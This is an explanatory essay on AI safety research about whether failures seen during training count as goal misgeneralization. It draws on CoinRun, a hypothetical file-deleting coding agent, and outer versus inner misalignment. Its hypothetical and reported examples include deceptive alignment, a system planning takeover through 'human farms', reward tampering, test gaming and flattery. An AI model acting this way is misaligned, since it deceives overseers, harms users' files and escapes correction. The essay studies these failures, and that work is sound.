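# Do failures that already appeared in training count as misgeneralization?

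## Training, deployment and four ways a failure can reach users

Developers make most current AI systems by machine learning. They let a program practise on examples or tasks, adjust it according to how well it does, and then release it. When a released system misbehaves, AI safety researchers often call the failure misgeneralization, meaning that a system that behaved well in training behaves badly in new situations. The term doesn't fit well if the system had already done the same thing in training. The developers may have seen the fault and left it in, or missed it because it was rare. A fault can also be so rare that it first appears after release, even though the tasks have not changed. Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as misgeneralization, partly because "training" can mean several different things.

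### Sample, distribution, environment

The training sample is the set of episodes or examples that the system trained on. An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. The training distribution is the process that generates the sample, and it includes situations that could have come up in training but didn't. For example, if ten throws of a die produce no six, a six is still part of the distribution even though it is missing from the sample.

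Learning theory keeps the two apart as a matter of routine. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the textbook form. A learner wants a system $h$ with a low expected loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\ell(h,x)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of examples $x$ and $\ell$ measures how badly $h$ does on each. The learner never gets to see $\mathcal{D}$, only a finite number of draws from it. The classical guarantees run from those draws to further, unseen draws from the same $\mathcal{D}$, and they stop there.

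An expected loss is an average, so it can be low even when a model fails badly on rare cases in $\mathcal{D}$. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate this with a driving model that learns by imitating people. The model can improve its score by predicting more exactly how a human drifts left or right on a wide road, where the drift hardly matters, while getting worse at a rare hazard, say by giving a 50% probability to hitting it. The hazard is too rare to add much to the average loss, so the car can score well and still crash, even if the roads don't change after training.

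"Training environment" should mean the simulator, task set or setting in which the system trains, but in practice authors use it for the training sample or the training distribution, often without saying which. A claim that a failure existed in the training environment may therefore mean that the failure happened during training, or only that it could have.

Deployment is the use of a system for real tasks, either by the public after release or by the developer's own staff. Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment in which situations come up or how often they do. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Benjamin Plaut from February 2026, cites a study of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from a single hospital. The networks did worse on images from other hospitals than on held-out images from the original one. All the test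 images were new to the networks, but only those from other hospitals came from a different distribution.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) made it the standard example of a system that learns the wrong thing from a correct reward in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. In Plaut's retelling, such an agent collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training.

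Then the researchers moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still cleared the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Moving right and fetching the coin required the same behaviour in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between them. "Move right" is a proxy goal, an unintended goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in most training situations. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing situation, in which pursuing the proxy goal leads to poor performance on the intended one. This experiment had no such levels in training, though Langosco and colleagues also ran versions that changed the coin's position in some training levels.

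An agent that simply runs right will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so measuring how far the agent ignored the coin requires a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found almost identical rewards whether the coin was visible or invisible. A slight tendency to move towards the coin may therefore have survived in the first version and not in the second, but in both versions any such tendency was far too weak to make the agent collect the coin reliably.

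In a further test, Langosco and colleagues examined whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the end wall. They gave it a wall that it could walk through, and it kept going all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned to move right. Yet the part of the same system that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so one network had picked up two different proxies. The agent's "goal" here describes what it does and need not correspond to anything it represents internally.

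In the previous section's terms, the levels that the agent played are the training sample, and the level generator, which always puts the coin at the far right, is the training distribution. A fresh level from that generator is a new situation without distribution shift, and a level with the coin in the middle is a new situation with distribution shift. The roughly 5% of episodes in which the trained agent still missed the coin are failures inside training. Because the coin was at the far end, the agent presumably missed it by dying or getting stuck on the way, and Langosco and colleagues count those outcomes separately, as failures of capability.

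Distribution shift can occur when only the proportions of familiar objects change, without any new object or place. In another of their experiments, Keys and Chests, the agent opens chests with keys and earns reward only for the chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of the keys were useless.

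### What the definitions require

Goal misgeneralization is misgeneralization in which the system stays competent but acts as if it pursued an unintended goal, as the CoinRun agent did. An agent that walked into the first obstacle after the change would also be misgeneralizing, but this wouldn't be goal misgeneralization because the agent would no longer be competent.

Langosco and colleagues turn this into a formal test. They compare two explanations of the agent's trajectory $\tau$, the record of what it did in an episode. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward function, and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability averaged over candidate reward functions. The second is that the agent was a device, a rule that turns observations into actions without pursuing a goal, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ is the average over such rules. An agent's goal has misgeneralized if, in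 an environment outside the training distribution, its reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average. They tried the test on constructed paths through a small grid. For paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means more probable). For paths that wandered at random until they reached a memorised route, the values were 72 and 69, which narrowly favours the device explanation.

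*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that "low" has no numerical threshold. This matters for rare failures because an agent that wrecks one task in ten million has a very high average reward, so it would not meet the definition under any ordinary threshold, whether or not conditions had changed.

A deeper disagreement is about where the bad behaviour has to occur. Langosco and colleagues require some aspect of the environment to change. Shah and colleagues describe two settings of a network's parameters that both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, and training may produce either. They mostly study cases where the test data come from another distribution, which they say raises the risk, but they do not require this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a goal that looks correct during training and turns out to be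 wrong at deployment time. Read literally, that wording does not require a change of conditions either. The disagreement matters a great deal for a failure that is merely rare, but not for CoinRun, where the moved coin satisfies every version of the definition.

Specification gaming, a related concept, occurs when a system scores well on a flawed reward or instruction by behaving in a way that its designers did not want. Researchers call this reward hacking when the system exploits a training reward. Langosco and colleagues note that the high score separates specification gaming from goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent scored badly on a correct reward, because the game rewarded collecting the coin and the agent ran past it.

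Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization can also occur together. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) attribute specification gaming to a wrong specification and goal misgeneralization to one that leaves several goals open. In an experiment they describe as involving both, language models were trained in settings that rewarded small abuses, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and some occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward.

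### A coding agent with four histories

CoinRun's failure is too clear-cut to be an ideal test case for the dispute, because the moved coin never occurred in training and could not have. Most of the hard questions concern failures that did occur in training, or nearly did. A constructed example with round numbers is easier to handle for those questions than any real incident.

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes files to make a failing test pass, which its users never want. Its developers train it on 1 million episodes, each a programming task in some repository (a project's store of code and tests). After release, it carries out 100 million tasks. Four versions of this example differ in how often and where the agent deletes files.

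In case 1, a seen and unfixed failure, the agent does so in 1 episode in 20, or about 50,000 episodes in training. The developers see this but decide the agent is useful enough to release anyway.

Case 2 is an unnoticed failure. The rate is 1 in 100,000, so the agent deletes files about ten times during training, and nobody notices because nobody reads all million transcripts.

Case 3 is an unsampled failure with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The agent probably never deletes a file in training, though it eventually would if training included more episodes of the same kind. Users run 100 million tasks, so they can expect about ten deletions.

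In case 4, the agent deletes files only in one kind of repository, and training never included that kind. Perhaps the developers took all their tasks from small projects in a single programming language, and a customer has a huge repository that uses five. More episodes from the same source would not have helped, because the source had no such repositories.

| Case | Rate of deletion | Did it occur in training? | Was it seen? | Did conditions change? |
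|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Seen and unfixed | 1 in 20 | Yes, about 50,000 times | Yes | No |
| 2. Unnoticed | 1 in 100,000 | Yes, about ten times | No | No |
| 3. Unsampled | 1 in 10 million | Probably not | No | No |
| 4. New kind of repository | Only in that kind | No | No | Yes |

CoinRun belongs in the bottom row. The driving model that mishandles a rare hazard belongs in one of the two middle rows, depending on whether the hazard ever appeared in training.

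The "No" in the last column is a stipulation that users' tasks come from the same process as the training tasks, with the same frequencies, which is seldom exactly true in real deployments. The table also omits what reward the deletions received in training. If the developers rewarded the agent for passing tests, a deletion may well have received full reward, and then cases 1 and 2 look like specification gaming. They do not if a reviewer penalized the deletions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same ambiguity in code that passes every supplied test but has a bug on an untested input, because either reward hacking or an ordinary failure to generalize can produce such code.

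Plaut holds that issues which also appeared in the training environment are not misgeneralization, whether they were "observed but not fixed" or "not observed due to rarity". The 50,000 tolerated deletions were observed but not fixed. The second category is harder to apply, because it fits case 3, where no deletion happened, as well as it fits case 2, where ten happened but nobody observed them.

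Ten deletions leave ten transcripts on a disk, where a search could find them. The learning algorithm also processed those ten episodes, so the agent received some feedback on deleting files. If no deletion happened, there is no transcript or feedback, and the developers could learn of the problem only by running the agent for longer or testing for it deliberately. The word "manifested" suggests that Plaut means the training sample, in which case the exclusion would not cover a failure that was never sampled. But the agenda's introduction refers to issues that "existed in the training environment" without anyone finding them before deployment, and a disposition to delete one time in ten million could be said to exist there even if the agent never acted on it.

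Everyone can agree that the failure in the unfamiliar repository is misgeneralization, provided that the agent behaved well on the repositories it trained on. Whether the other three cases count is an open question.

The answer might matter because researchers propose remedies for failures they call misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues' suggestions for goal misgeneralization include using more diverse training data, and keeping several learned functions and deferring to people when the functions disagree. Plaut wants agents to recognise unfamiliar or uncertain situations and ask for help. But if an agent deletes files in one out of twenty ordinary tasks, it does so in a familiar situation, and a detector of unfamiliar situations may not flag it.

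The answer might also affect estimates of how common goal misgeneralization is. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to show it, so the examples give little idea of how likely it is in practice. Anyone estimating that likelihood from the record of deployed systems must first decide which failures to count.

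## The case for excluding them: misgeneralization requires a change of conditions

Plaut leaves these failures out because developers watch a system in training before they decide to release it. One hopes, he writes, that it did nothing bad in training, because "otherwise, why was it deployed?" If it then does something bad in deployment, the likely explanation is a difference between the two environments.

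This argument rests on two premises. The one he states is that developers probably wouldn't release a system they had seen do harm. The unstated one is that a finished system keeps behaving the same way as long as it meets the same kinds of situation, which is nearly true by construction if the system has stopped learning. The network turns inputs into outputs in the same way before and after release, so if it misbehaves more often after release, by more than chance would explain, the inputs must have changed. The first premise is therefore the weaker one, because developers may not have seen the harm or may have been willing to tolerate it.

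Plaut grants exceptions on this point for faults that developers missed because they were rare or testing was inadequate, and for faults that developers saw and accepted. The coding agent that deletes files in 1 task out of 20 would delete files in about 5 million of 100 million user tasks, and it would be wrong to infer from those deletions that conditions had changed. How reliable the inference is in general depends on how often developers release systems with known faults.

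He also doesn't think a change of conditions is sufficient. He accepts that adding agents is a kind of distribution shift, but if several agents that each behave safely alone cause harm together, he doesn't call it misgeneralization. He describes his framework as one useful lens among others, so the exclusion only limits the scope of his agenda and doesn't imply that the excluded failures are harmless.

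One of his real-world examples fits the exclusion badly. He cites a 2021 study by Kärkkäinen and Joo, which found that face classifiers did poorly on non-white faces if their training data overrepresented white ones, and that the same kind of model did better after training on a balanced set. But a dataset that overrepresents white faces may still contain other faces. If the classifier was already getting those wrong in training, and somebody missed the fault or left it, his own rule would exclude it. Using the classifier on a more varied population would then only make an existing fault more frequent.

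### Alignment as behaviour

The exclusion also follows from how Plaut defines alignment. Researchers often call an agent aligned if its true goal matches the one its designer intended. Suppose a designer wants an agent to make as many paperclips as possible within legal and ethical limits, and the agent learns only to make as many as possible. Its goal is wrong, but if it never gets an opportunity to break the law, it may act just as an aligned agent would. Calling it misaligned anyway relies on an internal goal that nobody can observe directly and that, in Plaut's view, may not even be a coherent concept. He prefers a definition based on observable behaviour, under which an agent that acts aligned is aligned, at least in that situation. The remaining question is whether the good behaviour carries over to other situations.

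Under that definition, an agent that deletes files in ordinary training tasks is already misaligned in ordinary tasks. When it deletes files in ordinary tasks after release, it is repeating what it did in training. "Misgeneralization" would be an odd name for this, because the agent had no good behaviour in this respect that could have failed to carry over.

Someone who defines alignment by goals has less reason to exclude failures that appeared in training. If the paperclip agent had the wrong goal all along, the same defect causes a theft during training and a theft after release, and whether it appeared early depended on whether the agent had an opportunity to steal. Plaut doesn't reject this goal-based description. He thinks that trying to be safe and failing is significantly different from not trying, and that a purely behavioural definition cannot express this difference.

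Plaut counts deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only because someone is watching, as misgeneralization. Plaut argues that going from supervised to unsupervised conditions is itself a distribution shift, and the one that activates the deception. The system behaved well in training and badly in a new situation, so its failure fits a behavioural definition. Shah and colleagues reach a similar result with two imagined systems, one that does its task as intended and one that pursues something else but knows that people may shut it down if it acts badly. Both behave identically in training, so developers can't tell from the training scores which one they have.

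This reply may count too many differences as changes of conditions. After release, a deceptive system might receive a request that matches, word for word, one it handled well in training, except for some small sign that nobody is checking. If a difference that small is a change of conditions, then a different date seems to be one too, and every task after release has a later date than every task in training. Every failure in deployment would then occur under changed conditions, so the exclusion would not rule anything out.

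The view also needs to require that the change in conditions contribute to the failure, though Plaut does not spell this out. One test is to restore the old condition and see whether the failure goes away. A deceptive system would behave well again once it had reason to think someone was watching, but setting the clock back to a training date would not stop a coding agent that deletes files in 1 task out of 20.

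### Support in the published definitions

Langosco and colleagues set the clearest precedent for requiring a change of conditions, because they define goal misgeneralization with a formal test that applies only outside the training distribution. They also require a proxy goal that diverges from the intended one in the new environment. They acknowledge that a learned system could deceive people or seek power on the training distribution too, but they treat that as a separate concern because it falls outside their definition.

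Later papers still require a change of conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as competent pursuit of unintended goals on out-of-distribution inputs. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise concerns an agent that pursues the wrong goal on "new distributions", outside the set it trained on.

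Shah and colleagues support the other half of the case for exclusion, that good behaviour has to come first. They chose examples to meet a criterion they label "misgeneralization", which says that the model should be trained to behave well in the training setting and then behave badly in deployment "zero-shot", without further training there. An agent that deletes files in 1 training task out of 20 hardly meets the first part. But Shah and colleagues do not require a change of conditions. Langosco and colleagues do require one, and only assume a high reward in training, so the two definitions support different halves of Plaut's position.

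Neither definition specifies how good the behaviour in training must be. Requiring a change of conditions also differs from excluding every failure that appeared in training. Plaut imposes both requirements, and a failure that occurs occasionally in training but becomes far more common after conditions change meets only the first.

### A remedy for unfamiliar situations

Plaut also has a practical reason for grouping failures this way. His remedy, asking for help or falling back on something safe, is for unfamiliar or uncertain situations. In his example, a robot has learned to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients, and one day a vase is in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with the training data. Studying that data more carefully wouldn't settle the matter, so the robot has to ask.

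A detector of unfamiliar situations may not flag the file deletions in ordinary tasks, but the developers can address them more directly by correcting the feedback and training again.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides the work in much the same way. Its method trains agents in situations that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, which assumes that developers can produce such situations before release and reward the agent correctly in them. When no accessible training level distinguishes the two, the paper says other assumptions may be necessary and points to research on asking for help.

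The mathematics in Plaut's agenda relies on the same division. In a theorem he proved with Sarah Liaw, an agent chooses at each step between following its trained policy and abstaining, which always earns 0. The agent can measure how far each situation is from a fully familiar one. It acts in situations near the familiar one unless it has enough evidence that acting there does harm, and it always abstains in situations very far away. Liaw and Plaut show that the agent's average shortfall against the best possible policy shrinks towards zero over time. But they assume that the trained policy earns a positive reward in the fully familiar situation, since it performed well in training, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a system whose policy does harm there.

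A different project in the agenda fits the division less well. A team including Plaut and led by Vamshi Krishna Bonagiri gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving software tools, and added an instruction to quit in certain circumstances, for example if the model could not rule out negative consequences of its next action. Safety scores rose by 0.40 on average on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by 0.03. Most of the trigger here is risk, and a risk can be perfectly familiar. A coding agent with this instruction might stop before deleting files in the most ordinary repository. (As Plaut notes, the experiment can't separate the effect of being able to quit from the effect of a reminder about safety.)

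Conversely, the remedy may not work on some failures that Plaut counts as misgeneralization. He includes deceptive alignment, but accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the remedy as part of training, to keep agents from becoming misaligned, not to catch those that already are. The remedy therefore gives some support to his boundary, but the failures it can address are not exactly those he counts as misgeneralization.

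### Asking for help in CoinRun

CoinRun allows a direct test of whether an agent can notice a change of conditions. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the far right, and a second "expert" agent on levels with the coin in random places. They then put the first agent into the random-coin levels and let it ask for help at any time step. When it asked, the expert chose the action for that step. They ran each version on 1,000 levels and compared the average reward with the share of steps on which the agent asked for help. One rule for when to ask is better than another if the agent earns more reward while asking equally often, since each request takes up a supervisor's time.

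The first five rules for requesting help relied on how sure the agent was of its next move. Under one, the agent requested help whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a cut-off. All five beat having no help, with no significant difference among them. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin.

The researchers set the cut-offs at percentiles of the agent's confidence on ordinary training levels. With a cut-off at the 20th percentile, the agent's confidence would fall below it on 20% of training steps. In the random-coin levels, the agent also asked for help on very nearly 20% of steps, and the other percentiles matched just as closely. If moving the coin had made the agent less confident overall, that share would have risen. The requests clustered at the wall, so their timing carried some information,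 but their total number carried almost none.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector. It learns the smallest sphere that contains the training observations, in a feature space that it also learns, and scores a new observation by its distance from the centre. It barely improved on the confidence rules when applied to raw screen images, and did better on the agent's internal representation of the screen. Neither version beat asking at random with a fixed probability on every step, which roughly tied with the anomaly detector and clearly beat the confidence rules.

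To find out why, they trained two controllers directly on the random-coin levels to decide at each step whether the agent or the expert should act. Developers could seldom do this in practice, because they don't have the deployment situations in advance, but it shows what information was available. The controller that received the raw image chose the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that received only the agent's internal representation chose the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins were. Both did far better than the other rules. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin at all. This is consistent with an earlier measurement by Langosco and colleagues, who found that across 950 images,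 the presence of a coin had no significant effect on the reward their agent's network predicted.

So this agent could barely detect the change that makes CoinRun a standard case of misgeneralization. A change in conditions is a fact about the environment, and an agent that has learned to ignore the relevant part of the environment is an unreliable indicator of that change.

Plaut's agenda summarises a 2026 follow-up by Pavel Czempin, Tu Trinh and colleagues, in which the expert takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks for help. The baseline was to decide at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Two simple rules performed best. MaxProb asks when the agent's most likely action has too low a probability, and Heuristic asks at each step with a fixed probability $q$. Anomaly detectors, including Deep SVDD, did not beat the baseline. Heuristic is essentially the random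 asking that beat MaxProb in the 2024 experiment. MaxProb probably improved because a single request at the wall was now enough for the expert to go back and get the coin.

It may seem strange that a rule which takes no account of the screen should beat one built to find anomalies. The explanation is that Heuristic works as a clock. The chance that the agent has asked by step $t$ is

$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

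With $q$ at 1%, the chance that the agent has asked at least once is about 39% after 50 steps and 95% after 300. Collecting the coin ends the level, so an agent that gets the coin quickly will often finish without asking, while an agent waiting at the wall will almost certainly ask eventually. Plaut describes the rule as asking after working on a task for a while without solving it. He notes that it works only because going to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, asking there would be too late, and he suggests building that version next.

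Neither of the successful rules directly detects a change of conditions. Heuristic responds to lack of progress, so it would also call the expert for an agent stuck behind an obstacle in an ordinary training level. MaxProb responds to uncertainty, which can arise anywhere. Plaut treats uncertainty as a useful proxy for distribution shift and other risky situations. That is reasonable if the goal is safer agents, but it weakens the argument that the remedy identifies a separate class of failures. An agent that deletes files quickly and confidently would trigger neither rule, whether or not the repository was familiar.

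### When two failures are the same

The CoinRun agent also shows a difficulty with the exclusion. At the end of training, the agent still missed the coin in about 1 level out of 20. It must have failed far more often earlier, because an agent that learns by trial and error starts out doing almost everything wrong. If any issue that also appeared in training is not misgeneralization, someone has to decide which deployment failures are the same issue as a training failure, and the agenda offers no test for this.

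The rule gives the wrong answer if it classifies failures by outcome alone. "The agent didn't get the coin" describes failures both in training and after the coin moved, so the rule would exclude the field's standard example, which is also one of Plaut's main examples. Limiting the rule to faults that the finished agent still has would take care of the failures early in training, but not the remaining 5%.

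A failure recurs only if the system does the same thing and it is unwanted for the same reason. Behaviour alone isn't enough to identify a failure, because the agent also ran to the right when it succeeded. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user's meetings with friends and kept booking them during a pandemic, when she wanted video calls. The assistant was doing what it had always done, which became a failure only when circumstances changed.

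A finer distinction works for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues separate failures of capability, such as dying or getting stuck, from running past the coin to the end of the level. These are two separate problems, and only the first appeared in training, because the coin was always at the end of the level.

But any two failures differ if they are described in enough detail. If one deletion removes a test file from a Python project and another removes a settings file from a Rust project, a developer could always describe the second as a new problem. Sorting failures by cause would exclude every case of goal misgeneralization, even though the cause is what developers have to fix. The tendency that led the agent past the coin had also led it to the coin in training, so by that standard the issue existed in training as soon as the agent learned the tendency. Sorting by cause would also require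 claims about internal causes, which Plaut's behavioural definition was supposed to avoid.

Even the finer distinction fails in another experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. A share of 2% greatly improved the agents' pursuit of the coin, and higher shares helped more. In the test levels, every coin was placed randomly, and when an agent still ran past one, they recorded it as goal misgeneralization. But such an agent had very likely run past some coins in training too. Plaut's clause excludes this case because the failure is the same under any sensible description, while Langosco and colleagues' definition includes it because the conditions changed a great deal, from a few randomly placed coins to all of them.

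Comparing rates deals with this case better than a yes-or-no rule. Suppose a system has stopped learning, and let $P(F\mid s)$ be its probability of a failure $F$ in situation $s$, where $s$ covers everything that affects its behaviour or makes that behaviour unwanted. Then the difference between its failure rate in deployment and its failure rate under training conditions is

$$\sum_s \big[P_{\rm dep}(s)-P_{\rm train}(s)\big]\,P(F\mid s).$$

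If every situation is as frequent in deployment as in training, the sum is zero. The argument for exclusion is therefore right that without a change of conditions, such a system fails at the same rate as in training. But by the same formula, most of a failure's frequency in deployment can result from a change of conditions even if the failure also appeared in training. Only the excess over the rate that training conditions would have produced would count as misgeneralization.

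Suppose the coding agent deletes files in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, but in 1 of every 10 tasks in huge repositories that use five languages. Training included no repositories of this kind. If they supply 1 million of the agent's 100 million tasks after release, about 100,000 deletions will occur in them and about 990 in all the other tasks. Under a strict reading of Plaut's clause, none of these deletions is misgeneralization, because the agent had already deleted files about ten times in training. Yet about 99% of them occur in the unfamiliar repositories, where his remedy would be most likely to work.

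The old failures needn't be negligible, even in CoinRun. In Plaut's graph of the 2026 results, the unaided agent's average return is at least about 8, where 10 is the reward for the coin. The agent therefore missed the coin in at most about 1 level in 5, and must have bumped into it by accident in many of the others. If it still died or got stuck in about 1 level in 20, roughly a quarter or more of its failures after the coin moved were of a kind it already had in training.

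Comparing failure rates requires measuring how often the finished system produces each kind of failure under training conditions. Developers have that number for a failure they saw and tolerated, but not for one that nobody noticed. For a failure that never occurred in training, they can only calculate an upper limit on the rate.

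## The case for sorting failures by the feedback given in training

The coding agent's developers may have rewarded or penalized its deletions, and the fix depends on which they did. If they rewarded all 50,000 deletions they saw, they taught the agent to delete files. If they penalized all 50,000 and the agent kept deleting files, correcting the feedback won't solve the problem. Some researchers therefore sort failures by whether the feedback was right, and give less weight to whether conditions changed after release.

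In January 2023, Rohin Shah, first author of the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, described a scheme that classifies failures by whether the feedback on the actual training data was bad. If it was, the failure is a feedback failure, which researchers often call outer misalignment. If the feedback was good but the system generalized poorly and behaved badly anyway, it is a generalization failure, or inner misalignment. Shah sees this distinction as useful because developers can fix a feedback failure by fixing the feedback, and a generalization failure by using more varied training data or otherwise changing how the system generalizes.

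The word "actual" matters because of how these systems learn. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, each episode changes the system's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is the record of the episode, $R(\tau)$ is its reward, $\pi_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the system acts that way, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The gradient points in the direction that makes the same actions more probable, so a positive reward makes the agent likelier to repeat them and a negative reward makes it less likely. An episode that never took place adds nothing to $\theta$, whatever reward it would have received.

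Some other schemes do depend on hypothetical rewards. Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts with one. When a trained system competently does something undesirable in a new environment, this scheme classifies the failure by the reward that the original reward function would give that behavior. A high reward points to a fault in the reward function, and a low one to goal misgeneralization. The reward is easy to determine in CoinRun, where code computes it, but with human raters, somebody has to guess what they would have said about situations they never saw. A commenter on Shah's essay argued that even a correct guess is irrelevant, because a reward that nobody gave can't have influenced the system.

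### Two pull-request scenarios

Shah used two scenarios to show how unstable judgements about outer and inner misalignment are. In the first, developers train a system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Programmers check each request and merge it if it is useful, and they never misjudge one during training. The system earns a reward for each merge. After release, it builds "human farms", where people have to spend all day merging changes that only add useless print statements. The second scenario adds that the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful code to win the programmers' trust, while already planning to take over.

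When Shah put these scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers, most called scenario 1 outer misalignment and almost all called scenario 2 inner misalignment. But scenario 2 is scenario 1 with more information, so anyone sure that scenario 2 was inner misalignment should at least have left scenario 1 open. One commenter defended giving both answers because bad feedback seemed the more likely cause given only scenario 1. Shah doubts that this explains most of the answers, and says that people quickly changed their minds once they discussed the question.

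His own scheme classifies failures consistently, but only once someone defines good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both scenarios are generalization failures, because the programmers merged only useful code. If it means rewarding good outputs when the system chose them for the right reasons and not when it chose them for bad ones, scenario 2 becomes a feedback failure, because the programmers rewarded useful code that the system wrote to deceive them. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, because the system's reasons for writing useful code are unspecified.

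Taken literally, the stricter standard would make CoinRun a feedback failure too, since the game rewarded an agent that reached the coin only because it was running right. The same would hold for any proxy goal that earned reward in training, so the generalization category would cover very little. Raters also usually can't meet the standard, because they see what a system does and have to infer why. Ngo mentions speculative proposals for rewards that depend on a network's internal activity, and he would welcome the resulting change in labels, because a failure that developers can trace to a missing penalty is easier to fix. The lenient standard is enough for the file deletions, because deleting a user's files is a bad output whatever the reason.

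### Unnoticed badness and wrong reasons

Daniel Dewey makes a similar distinction between two problems in *My understanding of the alignment problem*. In the first, evaluation breakdown, a system's behaviour becomes so sophisticated that its evaluators can no longer fully understand it, and the system can get good evaluations by hiding bad outcomes. He compares this to a company that uses its money and expertise to keep regulators uninformed. In the second, high-level distribution shift, some broad feature of the system's situation changes, but the system remains competent because the basic workings of the world stay the same. For example, a system trained to maximize a company's profit might continue to do so in a national emergency, or start committing fraud once it could get away with it.

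When Ngo objected that everything in the real world shifts all the time, Dewey restated the argument more briefly. If a system misbehaves in use, usually either it behaved that way in training and nobody noticed that the behavior was bad, or it never trained on a similar enough situation.

This version depends on what people noticed, which may differ from the feedback the system received. An automatic check can penalize a deletion that no person sees. The developers who watched 50,000 deletions had noticed that the deletions were bad and had trained the agent on similar situations, so their agent fits neither half of this version. Dewey says only "usually", and he expects that methods further from standard deep learning could produce other kinds of failure, but developers can release a system with a known fault with standard methods too.

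Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, focuses more closely on the reward. He imagines a programmer who wants a system that tries to do X but ends up with one that tries to do something else. If the reward depends only on external behaviour, this can happen in two ways. The system was rewarded for doing the wrong thing, or it was rewarded for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons. (Each has a counterpart in which the reward function punishes something it shouldn't.) Byrnes thinks that if the reward function rarely rewards the wrong thing, it is about as good as a reward function based on behaviour can be, and replacing it with another of the same type would only make matters worse. The programmer would have to change something else, such as the training environment.

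Both pull-request scenarios count as doing the right thing for the wrong reasons under Byrnes's division, because the system was never rewarded for useless code in training. He also thinks that a good reward function for advanced AI would depend partly on what the system is thinking, and that the division doesn't work for such rewards.

### What feedback did the deletions get?

If the developers rewarded the deletions they saw, the fault lies in the feedback under both Shah's scheme and Byrnes's. "Misgeneralization" would be a poor name for this failure, because the agent learned to do what the developers rewarded.

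The developers may instead have ignored the deletions, and the effect would depend on how. If they scored each episode only on whether the tests passed, a passing episode with a deletion earned as much as one without, which amounts to rewarding a bad output. If they gave episodes with deletions a reward of 0, that would act as a penalty in many learning algorithms, which subtract the average reward before each update. The average is above 0 when most episodes earn something. If the developers removed these episodes from the training data, the agent got no feedback on them, and the developers did nothing about whatever had produced the tendency.

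A coding agent built on a language model also gets several kinds of feedback, and *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) associates a typical fault with each. The model first learns to imitate text and can pick up any vice in it. Training on human approval encourages flattery, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training on automatic checks encourages the model to do whatever passes the check, and training on another model's approval encourages tricks that fool the judge. A human rater might therefore penalize an agent for a deletion that an automatic test rewards, so no single verdict on "the feedback" would describe that agent. *Four LLM loss functions* suggests that a model trained on both automatic checks and another model's approval will try to work out from context which it faces, and misbehave accordingly.

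Faults that come from imitation are also hard to sort. A commenter on *Four LLM loss functions* attributes them to misgeneralization, and attributes faults from the other three kinds of feedback mostly to a misspecified reward. But according to the post, an imitating model has roughly the same faults as its training text. If that text includes programmers deleting tests they couldn't get to pass, a model that does the same has reproduced its training data faithfully, so it has hardly generalized badly.

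If an automatic check rewarded the ten unnoticed deletions, the feedback was bad. But those rewards can't have started the tendency to delete files, because the agent had to delete a file before it could earn the first one.

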